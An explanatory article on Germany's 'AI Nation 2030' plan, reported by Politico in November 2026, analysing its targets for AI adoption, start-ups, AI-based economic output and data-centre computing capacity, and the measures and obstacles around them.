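# Germany's plan to become an "AI nation" by 2030, first reported by Politico in November 2026

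## What Politico reported and where the plan came from

The AI Nation plan is the German federal government's programme for turning the country into a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. A task force of federal ministries wrote it between July and November 2026. The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (the digital ministry), created in 2025, led the work. The 39-page plan, titled *Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030* ("Germany as an AI nation 2030"), sets out numerical targets and 18 key measures for reaching them.

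The plan became public on 2 November 2026, when the news outlet Politico first reported on it. The German news agency dpa then also obtained the document. Its dispatch, which the Pforzheimer Zeitung ran as *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026), was online by mid-morning, before the government had presented the plan. The government published the full text the same day for its digital summit, a two-day conference in Berlin, where Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger presented it.

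Prime, a Russian state-owned news agency, quoted from the Politico article that evening in *В Германии разработали амбициозный план по развитию ИИ, пишет Politico* (2026). According to Prime, Politico reported the 2030 goal and three targets: a 300 per cent increase in AI capacity in German data centres compared with 2025, AI use in at least 80 per cent of large companies, and at least one AI application in 90 per cent of federal agencies. Politico also said that many key details, including funding, were missing and that the measures did not yet amount to budget decisions.

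Prime is a Russian state agency with its own reasons to open with the German plan's lack of funding, so its first sentence is a poor guide to how much weight Politico gave the point. Other sources do support the facts, though. dpa reports the same figures of 80 and 90 per cent, and Christian Grams, an IT blogger who read the whole document for Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), found the reservation about budgets on page 10.

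dpa's reporters drew a longer list of targets from the document and left money out altogether. By 2030, they wrote, 55 per cent of small and medium-sized companies should use AI, the number of AI start-ups should triple, and more than 10 per cent of economic output should be AI-based. Grams adds a target that neither agency mentioned: at least 80 per cent of the population should use AI in everyday life.

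The accounts also differ in wording, which matters for the target for federal agencies. Prime says an agency needs to have one AI application, dpa says it must use one for its core tasks, and Grams writes of "productive" use. An agency whose staff have a chatbot for polishing emails would meet the target as Prime describes it, but might well miss it under dpa's wording.

Much of the plan's political significance comes from the word "sovereign". Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to use, run and shape digital technology without depending wholly on foreign suppliers or governments. Merz called it "a truly existential question" on the day the plan came out, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*. The Decoder reported that an expert commission judged Europe's digital sovereignty "severely limited" because the EU depends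 one-sidedly on US companies for AI chips, models and cloud infrastructure.

The commission gives two examples of the risk that someone abroad will withdraw access to technology. By its account, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost the use of a Microsoft email account in May 2025 because Washington had put pressure on the company. That November, President Trump said he wanted to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, from selling its newest chips abroad. This risk is different from lagging behind technically, since a country could use excellent AI in every office and still face it. If German companies meet the 80 per cent target with American models, they will be more exposed to it than they are now.

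### From the coalition agreement to the task force

The Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) used the phrase "AI nation" before the plan, in the coalition agreement for Merz's government, but did not define it. According to Grams, the ministries concede in the plan that they had lacked a shared understanding of the term until now. Grams remarks that the government took a year and a half to define its goal.

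The plan's description of an "AI nation" is broad. As dpa quotes it in the Pforzheimer Zeitung, talent, capital, research, computing capacity and entrepreneurial initiative should come together in Germany, so that innovations turn quickly and responsibly into growth, prosperity and security, and also into social progress, participation and democratic resilience. It would be hard to show whether any country met this description, so in practice the numerical targets have to serve as the definition.

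Politico also broke the news of the task force, on 1 July 2026. *'Politico': Bundesregierung will KI-Taskforce einsetzen* (2026), a report from dpa's financial news service, dpa-AFX, credits Politico as its source. The task force first met the next day. Markus Richter, a state secretary in the digital ministry (the rank just below a minister), led it.

Accounts differ on who set up the task force. An agency report of 1 July, *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026), credits the Chancellery, Merz's own office. dpa's dispatch in November and Grams's summary of the plan both name the National Security Council, the committee in which the chancellor and senior ministers coordinate security policy. The July report probably describes the same decision, since the chancellor chairs the council and its staff work in the Chancellery. The later accounts deserve more trust on which body formally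 made the decision, because dpa and Grams had both seen the plan. A mandate from the council also fits the emphasis on sovereignty, since the government was treating AI as a matter of security as well as economic policy.

Richter's group first recorded what the ministries were already doing on AI and then looked for further needs, as Hesse (2026) describes in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*. Six working groups within the government drafted a description of the goal by the autumn, and in October the ministries turned it into a joint report of the federal government. Grams noticed in the chapter on procedure that the ministries also used the report to prepare communication messages for the summit.

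While that work was going on, the government's ambitions already looked more modest. *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026), a news report of 25 August, says the government wanted to catch up markedly and become number three, presumably behind the United States and China. It concludes that the government had apparently given up on a real top position. The plan fits that reading, since the ministries speak of narrowing the gap to the two leaders, not closing it.

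Only ministries sat on the task force, and the digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie thinks the plan reflects this. In *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), the group argues that many of the measures are familiar from the coalition agreements and digital strategies of recent years and now carry an AI label.

At least two of the headline targets support this. The research ministry, BMFTR (2026), had already announced in May the aim of generating 10 per cent of economic output with AI by 2030. The announcement was in a leaflet on the High-Tech Agenda, the government's research and technology programme of July 2025.

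The other inherited target is for AI computing capacity, the data-centre capacity available for training and running AI models. Planners often measure it in megawatts of electrical power because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. An increase of 300 per cent is a quadrupling, and news.osna.fm's *Germany Targets Double Data‑Center Capacity by 2030 to Quadruple AI Power* reports that officials had already included a quadrupling by 2030 in a first draft of a separate data-centre strategy. Politico was also the first to obtain that draft. According to the draft, German data centres of every kind had a grid connection capacity of 2,980 megawatts in 2025, twice the 2010 figure.

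Reusing measures in this way is not a fault in itself, since the task force began as an inventory. Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, an article for the public-sector newspaper Behörden Spiegel, presents the plan as the first joint roadmap. Germany has had an AI strategy since 2018, so on this view the new element is the ministries' agreement on one set of goals, indicators and measures. Whether that agreement adds anything to measures they were going to take anyway depends more on money and follow-up than on the plan's text.

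### The diagnosis: a growing gap and a closing window

The ministries begin by crediting Germany with a strong starting position, "especially in research". They then warn that the country risks falling steadily further behind the United States and China, and that it will soon run out of time to narrow the gap. They call the next 12 to 18 months decisive. Much of the coverage led with this timeframe, including dpa's dispatch and another agency report of the same day, *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026).

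Some of the evidence for the gap is in the plan itself. Grams cites its figures for private investment in AI in 2025, which are about 286 billion dollars in the United States and 3.9 billion in Germany. Grams calculates the difference as a factor of 73 and notes that Stanford University's AI Index has nearly the same American figure. For China, Grams cites a Bloomberg report of a state plan worth about 2 trillion yuan, or 295 billion dollars, over five years for a national network of AI data centres. The Chinese and American figures are not comparable, since the Chinese one is public money over five years and the American one is private money in a single year. Private investment also leaves out publicly funded research, which is where the ministries see Germany's strength, so the factor of 73 measures the commercial gap and is little evidence of whether German science is falling behind.

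The ministries make a similar comparison for computing infrastructure. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, they write that the United States and China are mobilising investments well above the EU's entire annual budget, and that the pace of the technology is overwhelming the state, its citizens and most companies. The expert commission in The Decoder's article separately found that Germany and Europe have strong research but few models and limited computing power. Because the two accounts largely agree, their description of the gap is fairly reliable.

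The deadline is less well supported. Counted from November 2026, the window closes between November 2027 and May 2028. Neither dpa nor Hesse reports a calculation behind those dates, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive them with much precision. The ministries argue that whoever fails to build up the technological foundations, talent, infrastructure and applications in time will depend on other people's decisions in the long run. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 18 months rather than, say, 36, unless some advantage of the leaders becomes permanent at about that point.

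The window makes more sense as a political deadline. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that 2030 is one year after the current legislative term ends. The period the ministries call decisive therefore falls entirely within this government's term, but its successor will have to answer for the targets. Merz spoke with the same urgency at the summit, describing an "epochal" change that is shifting power and resources on a vast scale, as Leisegang (2026) reports in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*.

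### Fields of action and key measures

Hesse sorts the plan into five fields of action. The government wants to spread AI in business and public administration, build powerful and independent infrastructure, secure access to especially advanced models, train and keep specialists, and strengthen both the safe use of AI and society's share in it. Grams gives the same list but counts six "dimensions" in the document, because the ministries treat society and AI security separately.

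A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie interprets the plan as continuing to rely on American suppliers for these models, with European models as a fallback. It considers the plan mostly a collection of familiar measures, with the explicit strategy for frontier models as the main exception.

The table below is an incomplete list of the measures, sorted by subject matter into Hesse's five fields. Nearly all of it comes from an analysis by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, which does not separate the 18 key measures from the smaller projects around them, so some entries may not be among the 18.

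| Field of action | Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Business and administration | Plattform Industrie 4.0 | An existing network of government, companies and unions for digital manufacturing |
| Business and administration | Data spaces | Shared rules and systems through which organisations exchange data |
| Infrastructure | Data-centre strategy | Expansion of data centres, including those for AI |
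| Infrastructure | AI gigafactories | Very large data centres for training AI models, with EU support |
| Infrastructure | IPCEI programmes | Large cross-border projects that EU states may subsidise together |
| Infrastructure | Semiconductor supply | More varied supply chains for chip production |
| Advanced models | Access to frontier models | "Sovereign" access to the most capable models worldwide |
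| Advanced models | European fallback models | Capable models from European companies and partner countries |
| Advanced models | Specialised and industrial models | Models for sectors where German companies have exclusive data and know-how |
| Advanced models | New approaches | Research on alternative AI and chip architectures |
| Advanced models | Bilateral partnerships | Closer cooperation with other countries; dpa names France and Canada |
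| Specialists | Skilled immigration | Simpler procedures for foreign specialists |
| Safety and society | AI security institute (AISI) | Expansion of the state body for testing and assessing AI systems |
| Safety and society | EU cybersecurity laws | Putting the EU's rules into effect in Germany |

Both entries in the last field concern security, and neither deals with society's share in AI. The list is partial, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie makes the same observation about the whole catalogue. It says "society" is the plan's official frame but hardly appears among the measures, which focus on industrial policy. Menzel likewise emphasizes getting the technology into broad use over computing power and models.

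## Business use of AI, start-ups and skilled workers

Under the plan, at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones should be using AI by 2030. The dpa report in the Pforzheimer Zeitung doesn't give the current share for either group.

The Federal Statistical Office's business survey, which covers companies with ten or more employees, provides a rough baseline for the targets. In 2024, just under half of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, as did roughly a fifth of smaller ones. Large companies would have to gain a little over five percentage points a year to reach 80 per cent in 2030, and smaller ones about six to reach 55 per cent. Among all the companies surveyed, the share rose by about eight points between 2023 and 2024. Use has very probably spread further since, so both targets look reachable without much government help. The 55 per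 cent target would be harder to reach if the ministries also count businesses with fewer than ten employees, which the survey leaves out.

The statisticians count a company as a user if it has at least one of several kinds of AI technology, such as software that generates text or recognises speech. A firm of 200 people with a single chatbot licence therefore counts as much as a carmaker that checks every weld with AI. If the ministries measure their targets in the same way, the figures will rise even where companies barely change how they work. Some firms will count as users simply because a supplier has added an AI assistant to the office software they already rent.

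The research ministry set a stricter standard in May 2026, in Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which breaks the High-Tech Agenda's AI goals down into milestones. By 2029, more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers should use AI in their core processes, so using a chatbot only for marketing copy would not count. But the indicator for this milestone is the share of such firms "with AI use", which does not show whether they use it in core processes.

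The plan's 55 per cent target differs from the roadmap's 50 per cent in more than size. It covers all sectors, allows one more year and, as dpa reports it, requires only that companies use AI. Federal agencies, by dpa's wording, must use AI in core tasks, so the ministries seem to have set a stricter condition for their own offices than for the companies whose productivity they want to raise.

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, had asked for more. Its *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025) proposed that within four years 90 per cent of companies should see AI as clearly worthwhile for themselves and benefit from it. Bitkom's members sell AI, so the high target is unsurprising. The proposal's focus on benefit is more useful, although asking managers whether they see a benefit is a subjective way to measure it.

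Average AI use among smaller companies will hide large differences between sectors, and Germany could reach 55 per cent even if most building firms still did not use it. The research ministry cites work by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) that identifies 43 sectors where AI is very important. AI is spreading very fast in the pharmaceutical and car industries, while the institute expects it to spread at a moderate pace in health care and farming and slowly in construction.

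### Three times as many start-ups, or four

In May the research ministry wanted to quadruple the number of AI start-ups from its 2025 level by 2030, to 4,000, which implies a starting point of about 1,000. In the November plan, the ministries wanted to triple the number. This looks like a lower target, but dpa does not mention the base year needed to compare the two.

If the ministries again count from 2025, they now want about 3,000 start-ups, a quarter fewer than in May. The number would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year, compared with 32 per cent under the old target. If they count from 2026, the number would have to triple in four years, which also requires growth of about 32 per cent a year. If the number had already risen by a third since 2025, tripling it from 2026 would give 4,000 companies, the same as the old target.

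The first reading is more likely, because the plan uses 2025 as the baseline for its AI computing capacity target. So the ministries probably became less ambitious, but the tripling alone doesn't prove it.

Either number also depends on which companies count as AI start-ups. In 2030 almost every young software company will use AI somewhere in its product, so a broad definition could add hundreds of firms. A count also gives a company of three people the same weight as one of three hundred. Since Germany is worried about the scale of its technology industry, the capital these companies raise or the number of people they employ would be a better measure.

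### What a tenth of the economy would be

Germany's gross domestic product was roughly 4.5 trillion euros in 2025, so a tenth of it was about 450 billion. If GDP grows by 3 per cent a year, including inflation, a tenth of it will be about 520 billion euros in 2030.

The goal is probably older than the May roadmap. *Fortschrittsbericht 2024/2025*, a progress report by the national AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, already calls it a central benchmark of the High-Tech Agenda in its foreword. dpa reports the plan's target as "more than" 10 per cent and Grams IT as "at least" 10 per cent, but nobody could measure the share precisely enough to distinguish the two.

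The larger difficulty is that the research ministry did not define "AI-based" in the roadmap, and dpa's report on the plan's version of the goal gives no definition either. The ministry set eight milestones under the goal, with indicators such as the number of test centres, start-ups and competitive AI products, but none of them measures a share of economic output. National accounts do not measure AI-based output either, because they sort output by industry and AI is not one of the industries.

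The target is out of reach if it counts only what companies earn by making and selling AI. The lowest estimate that Hightech Agenda Deutschland cites, from the data company Statista, puts the German AI market at 53 billion euros in 2032. That is little more than 1 per cent of today's GDP, and it is a market volume, which normally exceeds the value that German firms add themselves.

A broad reading would count everything that companies produce with some help from AI. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in the High-Tech Agenda Germany* comes close to this in English, describing output "supported by or directly generated through AI". Germany has almost certainly passed 10 per cent on this reading, since large companies that use AI account for far more than a tenth of the economy. The research ministry also expects practically every job in Germany to have some connection to AI by 2030. If that is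 right and the broad reading applies, the share in 2030 should be close to 100 per cent, so a target of 10 per cent would make no sense.

The middle reading counts the extra value that exists only because of AI. It is the most sensible of the three but the hardest to measure, since it requires estimating what the economy would have produced without the technology. The research ministry cites such an estimate by the research firm IW Consult, which puts the potential at 440 billion euros of gross value added in 2034. Of this, 330 billion would come from higher productivity and 110 billion from innovation in infrastructure and research.

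The total is almost exactly a tenth of today's GDP, but it is the potential for 2034, which firms will realise only if they use the technology well. If the 10 per cent target is read this way, Germany would have to realise all of that potential four years early to meet it.

The adoption targets would not be enough for that. The short version of Bitkom's paper also puts the potential of generative AI alone at 330 billion euros if half of all companies in Germany use AI. It links to an IW study made with Google, probably an earlier form of the same estimate. The plan's targets of 80 and 55 per cent would satisfy Bitkom's condition. Yet 330 billion euros is only about 7 per cent of GDP, and an estimate like this assumes that companies change how they work. The gain would be much smaller if half of all companies just had one chatbot licence each.

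The research ministry also cites a larger figure from the consultancy BCG, which sees a potential of about 660 billion euros for German suppliers by 2030. That figure describes the worldwide market they could serve, so it cannot be treated as a share of German output.

Where the AI comes from also affects how much it adds to German GDP. If a German manufacturer rents an American model, the fee is an import and does not count towards GDP, though the manufacturer's gains from using the model do. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie warns that one-sided dependence on American suppliers could move much of the value abroad in this way. The *Jahresgutachten 2026* (2026) from EFI, the government's advisers on research and innovation, similarly urges the government to avoid technological dependence and think about AI on a European scale.

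The 10 per cent target could be hopeless, already achieved or extremely ambitious, depending on a definition the government has not yet supplied. Until it does so, the target is of little use for judging whether the plan is working.

The table sets the plan's economic targets beside those of May.

| Subject | Roadmap, May 2026 | Plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | No milestone | At least 80 per cent use AI by 2030 |
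| Small and medium-sized companies | More than 50 per cent of manufacturers use AI in core processes by 2029 | 55 per cent, in all sectors, use AI by 2030 |
| AI start-ups | Four times the 2025 number by 2030, or 4,000 | Three times as many by 2030; dpa gives no base year |
| AI-based output | 10 per cent by 2030 | At least 10 per cent by 2030 (dpa: more than 10) |

### Help for companies and founders

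Most of the plan's measures for business are not new, so the research ministry's roadmap gives a fair picture of the way much of the help is supposed to work. The newer projects still lack money or legal force, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie.

Smaller companies can already turn to several networks of advice centres. The economy ministry has its Mittelstand-Digital centres, the research ministry its AI service centres and the labour ministry its Zukunftszentren ("centres for the future"). The EU and the federal states run more. Staff at these centres help firms to introduce AI and try out ways of training employees in the workplace. To improve this support, the government mainly wants to connect the centres more closely and extend what the AI service centres offer to more regions and subjects. Closer ties would help because a small firm might not know which centre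 to contact. It is less clear that they would bring in firms that have never looked for advice.

The research ministry also wants at least 100 worked examples by 2028 that other companies can copy, together with test centres and "real-world laboratories", where developers try out AI applications under practical conditions. These are meant to show that companies can comply with the EU's AI Act and still bring products to market.

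Data is a harder problem, and the research ministry calls it a current bottleneck. A machine builder that wants to predict when a part will fail needs records from many machines, most of which belong to its customers. Data spaces are supposed to let companies share such records, and the ministry wants to build and connect them in the main fields of AI use by 2030. An EU-backed project on industrial AI is also meant to help companies use data jointly, including across borders.

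Data spaces will not remove the legal doubts, however. In DIHK's *KI macht Zukunft*, the German chambers of commerce complain that companies often have only limited access to relevant data, and that firms hold back because they are unsure how data protection law fits with the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data. The chambers ask for clear rules, easier access to publicly funded data and advice for smaller firms. Advice is well covered. On clear rules, the research ministry promised in May to align digital and data protection laws better and cut them back. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie finds that EU laws such as the AI Act hardly appear in the plan, and calls this by far its biggest puzzle. If the chambers are right about the obstacle, this is a serious gap in a plan meant to get more than half of smaller companies to use AI.

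AI NATION, a programme for founders that shares its name with the plan, helps researchers turn their work into companies from hubs in Berlin, Munich and Darmstadt. It offers a grant for the founding phase and an accelerator for companies that want to grow and sell abroad. Each runs for six months and provides money, mentoring, workspace and contacts with investors. The research ministry also wants public authorities to buy more German and European AI, which would give young companies a first large customer.

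Six months of support can get a company started, but it doesn't pay for the years after that. DIHK names poor access to venture capital as one reason why Germany's strong AI research seldom leads to large businesses. The research ministry points to the government's separate start-up strategy, which includes new financing instruments. More capital for later growth would probably strengthen the industry more than additional start-ups would, although only the number of new start-ups counts towards the target.

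### Training and recruiting specialists

The skills measures serve both the small number of people who can build AI systems and the whole workforce, which has to learn to use them.

The Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap relies on general further training policy for the wider workforce. The federal government, the states, employers and unions want 65 per cent of people to take part in further training by 2030, 11 percentage points more than at the start. The Federal Employment Agency subsidises courses, and a recent law opened this support to all companies and simplified the rules. The target covers all kinds of training, so meeting it would not show that anyone had learned to work with AI.

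The government has already paid for new AI professorships, graduate schools and research groups led by younger scientists, and now wants to consolidate and extend these programmes, partly through the Global Minds Initiative. It also wants more women among AI students, researchers and developers. The roadmap contains no target for the total number of AI specialists and no figure for the share of women.

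Recruitment from abroad is the quickest route to more skilled workers, because a student who begins a degree in 2027 will barely have finished by 2030. The plan promises simpler procedures for skilled immigrants. Bitkom asked for much the same in 2025, calling for digital procedures that are uniform across the country. It also wanted compulsory computer science in schools and more AI degrees taught in English. Compulsory computer science may well be the most important of these measures in the long run, but it can do almost nothing for the 2030 targets. The federal states, which run the schools, would also have to introduce it.

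### The Ifo institute's warning

Ifo, an economic research institute in Munich, found that Germany is still not ready to benefit fully from the AI boom, Stanciuc reports, citing Reuters. It attributed this to a relatively small high-tech sector, weak digital public services, a shortage of skills and a continued reliance on paper.

The government at least partly agrees. Its measures on start-ups and specialists address the first and third of these weaknesses. Before the plan, it had already promised to catch up with more digital neighbours such as the Netherlands and Denmark. That promise was not a direct response to Ifo, but it is relevant to public services and paperwork.

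Companies' reliance on paper records is the weakness that the adoption targets are least likely to reveal. A company that keeps its orders in ring binders can count towards the government's 55 per cent target by buying a chatbot, but it will have to digitise the orders before AI can do much with them.

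## Four times the computing capacity for AI

Widespread use of AI by German companies requires computing capacity, and the government wants more of that capacity to be in Germany. Under the plan, AI capacity in German data centres should be 300 per cent higher in 2030 than in 2025, or four times as large. This requires growth of about 32 per cent a year for five years.

The federal government's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), the data-centre strategy that the cabinet adopted on 18 March, contains the baseline for the 2030 target. It uses estimates by the Borderstep Institute, a Berlin research organisation. Of the 2,980 megawatts that Borderstep counted in 2025, about 15 per cent served AI and supercomputers. The government rounds this to just under 500 megawatts, so the target of four times as much is a little under 2,000.

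In March the government also wanted to at least double total data centre capacity. Morgan Lewis' *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a non-binding framework, and repeating its AI target in the plan does not make that target any more binding.

The consultancy Deloitte, which the government cites in a footnote, puts the baseline much higher, at 1,600 megawatts, because it counts every data centre that could run AI. Four times that would be 6,400 megawatts, more than the government wants for all data centres together, so the ministries must mean Borderstep's figure.

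| | All data centres | AI and supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,980 MW | Just under 500 MW |
| 2026 | About 3,350 MW | 670 MW |
| 2030, Borderstep forecast of 2025 | 5,000 MW | About 2,000 MW |
| 2030, government target | At least 5,960 MW | At least four times 2025, or just under 2,000 MW |
| 2035, industry forecast | About 9,600 MW | 5,300 MW |

The figures for 2026 and 2035 come from a dpa-AFX report in BÖRSE ONLINE on new Bitkom data. The totals are calculated from the AI shares given in that report.

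Before the government adopted its strategy, Borderstep already expected AI capacity to reach about 2,000 megawatts. The AI target is thus close to what was forecast without the strategy. The target for all data centres is more ambitious, almost 1,000 megawatts above the forecast.

Growth is on course so far. Capacity for AI rose by at least a third in the first year, to 670 megawatts, and would have to keep growing by about 31 per cent a year to meet the target. The forecast for 2035 is slightly less encouraging, because steady growth towards 5,300 megawatts would give Germany only about 1,700 in 2030. The target therefore looks achievable but leaves little room for delays.

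The government measures capacity in megawatts of connected power, which doesn't show how much computing is done with that power. When members of the Left party asked about this in parliament, the government replied in *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026) that it had deliberately chosen connected power because it is the internationally accepted measure and the easiest to compare. Bitkom says modern servers are up to three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. If efficiency improved that much again, four times the power would provide up to twelve times the computing.

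But other countries will benefit from better chips too, so Germany's share of world capacity is a more useful measure of its position. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, writing for the Berlin think tank KIRA, put its share of AI capacity at under 2 per cent. They found that France, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were all expanding more ambitiously. According to *KI treibt weltweite Rechenzentrumskapazität bis 2035 auf das Vierfache*, a release by the consultancy Roland Berger, the world's total data-centre capacity will quadruple by 2035. Bitkom's figures imply that Germany's will roughly triple between 2026 and 2035. Germany's share could therefore fall even if the country meets its target.

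### What companies are building

The government has no complete list of the data centres that companies are planning or building. Companies have given it unpublished details of some projects in confidence. Nobody can therefore reliably add up the announced megawatts and compare them with the target. The government will check the numbers for the first time at the end of the legislative term, about a year before the deadline.

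Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) puts investment in German data centres at 23.5 billion euros in 2026, 57 per cent more than the year before. Hesse remains the leading location, and Brandenburg is growing fastest. Euronews' *Allemagne : près de 100 projets de centres de données pour l’IA* (2026) counts nearly 100 AI projects, including a new site in Leipzig. But an announced project may lack a grid connection, a permit or customers, and companies often build in stages over many years.

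One of the largest projects is the Schwarz Group's data centre in Lübbenau, a small town in Brandenburg. Schwarz is the German retail company behind the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, and its digital division wants to open the data centre at the end of 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026). In a speech to the Bundestag, the federal government said a German company, which it did not name, was investing 11 billion euros in Brandenburg. That matches the sum Schwarz announced for Lübbenau in 2025. Schwarz said the site would initially have a 200-megawatt power connection, with room for up to 100,000 AI chips.

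At full load all year, the 200-megawatt site in Lübbenau would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as half a million households. It would supply a tenth of the capacity Germany wants for AI in 2030. The country had 670 megawatts in 2026, so it needs six or seven sites of this size within four years to reach its goal.

### The tools in the data-centre strategy

The federal government has no programme that subsidises private data centres. In the strategy, it mainly tries to remove obstacles, most importantly the difficulty of getting a grid connection. Data centres compete for connections with factories that are switching to electricity, with large heat pumps and above all with battery storage. Battery developers have asked the four transmission grid operators for at least 100 gigawatts, many times what all German data centres would need in 2030.

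In late 2025 the government changed the connection rules so that such requests could not block data centres for years. It has also promised to propose new ways of allocating capacity. Transmission operators would get more freedom to reserve some for data centres, and in local grids a developer's reservation would depend on the project's progress.

Flexible connection agreements may help sooner, because data centres don't have to wait for new power lines. Under such an agreement, a data centre is connected early but accepts a limit on how much power it draws, either permanently or at certain times. The legal basis has existed since 2025, and the government now wants the industry to have model contracts. But expensive chips stand idle whenever the limit applies, so the agreements suit a site that fills up gradually better than one that needs full power from the first day.

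Most of the relief the government offers on electricity costs already goes to every consumer. It funds renewable energy support from the federal budget and subsidises transmission grid fees. It is also asking the European Commission, which decides the matter, to let data centres join a scheme that compensates heavy users for part of the carbon costs in their electricity price.

The government wants to identify preferred sites, especially former power stations, mines and factories that already have some infrastructure. Lübbenau fits this approach, since Schwarz is building there on the grounds of an old power station. The plan would also give municipalities a list of criteria for judging sites. To speed up permits, the government plans a "practice check" with operators to find out where procedures could be faster. State authorities and municipalities apply most of the law on permits, so the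 federal government can advise them but can't speed up their work by itself.

The tax measures are more concrete. Companies can write off up to 30 per cent a year on movable equipment, such as servers, if they invest between July 2025 and the end of 2027. The corporate tax rate then falls from 15 to 10 per cent, by one percentage point a year starting in 2028. The write-off is awkwardly timed for the AI target, because companies will have to buy many of the chips for 2030 after it expires.

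Another tax change concerns the towns that host data centres. When a company has several sites, municipalities normally share its trade tax according to the wages it pays at each. A data centre employs few people, so its host town gets little. In March the government promised only to examine a special rule, but Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026) reports that the cabinet has since adopted a reform. This is probably the most useful measure for winning over local councils, since it gives them a direct financial reason to approve data centres.

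Industry groups preferred the strategy's targets to its measures for meeting them. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the attention to grid connections but said the strategy left electricity prices and investment conditions unresolved. Bitkom (2026) called the strategy an important signal but not a great leap.

### The European gigafactories

The clearest offer of public money comes through the EU. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) describes four smaller sites with 25,000 to 75,000 specialised chips each and three larger ones with 40,000 to 100,000 each. Each smaller site could receive up to 1 billion euros of public money and each larger one up to 2 billion, for a maximum of 10 billion. This matches the "just under ten billion" in n-tv's *EU-Kommission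 startet Milliardenprojekt für KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Companies would have to provide the other 20 billion or so of the 30 billion total.

The German government wants at least one of these sites and pressed for it as soon as the call was announced, according to *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026). The government wants a German data-centre operator to lead the consortium and has promised to buy a guaranteed amount of computing time if a German bid wins. Researchers, public offices and the federal security authorities could use that time. The operator would have a reliable first customer, but the government expects the site to support itself commercially.

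n-tv reports that several German companies are competing. The most likely bidders are those that registered interest in a non-binding round in 2025: Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group, and the web-hosting company Ionos together with the construction group Hochtief. They face strong competition for the larger sites because Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are also backing bids for them.

The Commission plans to choose the winners by early 2027. In March, the German government had expected a decision in summer 2026 and no more than five sites. The winners will have 18 months to build, so a German gigafactory could open in the second half of 2028 if there are no further delays.

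An AI chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 chips would therefore draw about as much power as Lübbenau and contribute another tenth of the German target. Fox and colleagues had already included a gigafactory of this size in their comparison, and Germany still ranked behind the other countries. Winning the bid would help German researchers and start-ups that need computing time, but the target depends mainly on private data centres.

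### Power, chips and neighbours

About 80 per cent of the operators and experts in Borderstep's latest survey called limited grid connections the biggest challenge. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the government describes the problem similarly. The shortage is worst around Frankfurt, which has more than a third of German capacity and is running out of land and grid connections.

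For now, delivering several hundred megawatts to a single place is a bigger problem than the total amount of electricity. Data centres and smaller IT installations will use about 23 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, according to Bitkom, and 35 to 38 billion in 2030. In July the government was still citing an older forecast of 31 billion for 2030. Data centres account for about 4 per cent of German electricity use, and the country's overall consumption has fallen in recent years. The total will matter more by 2035, when Bitkom expects data centres and smaller IT installations to use 56 to 70 billion kilowatt-hours.

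Electricity is a data centre's largest running cost, and German prices are in the upper third internationally. Bitkom wants a lower electricity tax or a special industrial rate. Companies can train a model almost anywhere, so much of that work will go to places with cheap power, such as Scandinavia or parts of the United States. Germany has a better chance with applications that need a quick response, such as controlling factory machines, because these have to run fairly close to the user.

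German data centres rely on non-European hardware for AI, and the government admits that Europe has no competitive suppliers of processor cores or memory. It is helping to develop European AI chips through a joint EU project and wants at least some of the chips in the gigafactories to come from a European designer. These efforts are unlikely to replace many American chips by 2030, because a new design takes years to develop and needs software that customers are willing to use.

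Local opposition seems manageable so far. In Bitkom's survey, 66 per cent of people were open to a new data centre where they live, although 88 per cent thought data centres used too much energy. People may answer differently once a real project is planned nearby, and a few determined opponents can delay it.

Water use could become a reason to object to new data centres. Dachwitz (2026), in *Bundesregierung weiß nicht, wieviel Wasser ihre Ausbaupläne schlucken werden*, reports that the government apparently does not know how much water its planned expansion will consume, and that one service provider refused to give figures, citing "security risks". Bitkom replies that 65 per cent of German data centres use at most 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, Lübbenau at full load would need about 175,000 cubic metres a year, roughly the household use of 4,000 people. Sites that cool by evaporation,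 about a third of the total, can need far more. A dry region therefore cannot rely on the industry-wide figure, and the government should know how much water each large site would use before it recommends a location.

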